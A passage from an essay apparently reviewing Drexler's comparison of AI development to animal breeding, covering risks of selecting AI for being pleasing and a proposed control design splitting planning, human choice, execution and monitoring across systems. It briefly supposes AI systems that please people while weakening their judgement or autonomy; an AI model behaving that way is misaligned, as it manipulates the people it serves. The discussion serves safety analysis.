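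Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals and worries most about what happens if the selection succeeds. Developers select systems to be useful and pleasing to people, and a system can please people while weakening their judgement or their ability to act for themselves. Social media algorithms that maximise engagement have caused harm without having any goals of their own. This is much closer to the case of the broilers than to that of the African bees, because the selectors get what they measured and the damage occurs in something they didn't measure.

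If selection acts on parts and procedures, faults can also spread in ways they cannot among animals. Drexler notes that research groups quickly adopt one another's innovations, whereas bats could never copy birds' wings. A training procedure with an undetected flaw could pass between companies whose models share no ancestry. And if a product combines dozens of models, testing each one alone may repeat the mistake of ranking hens individually, since the harm may come from how the models interact.

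Drexler proposes dividing large tasks as organisations do. Some AI systems would draw up plans, people would choose among the plans, other systems would carry out limited parts of the work, and still others would monitor the results. He argues that he only needs to show that some capable and controllable designs exist, whereas a pessimist who thinks capability itself is dangerous must show that none do. That is a fair answer to the claim that safe AI is impossible, but it is less help in predicting how actual systems will behave, because companies may prefer to build, and customers to buy, a single agent that works for weeks without asking anyone for a decision.
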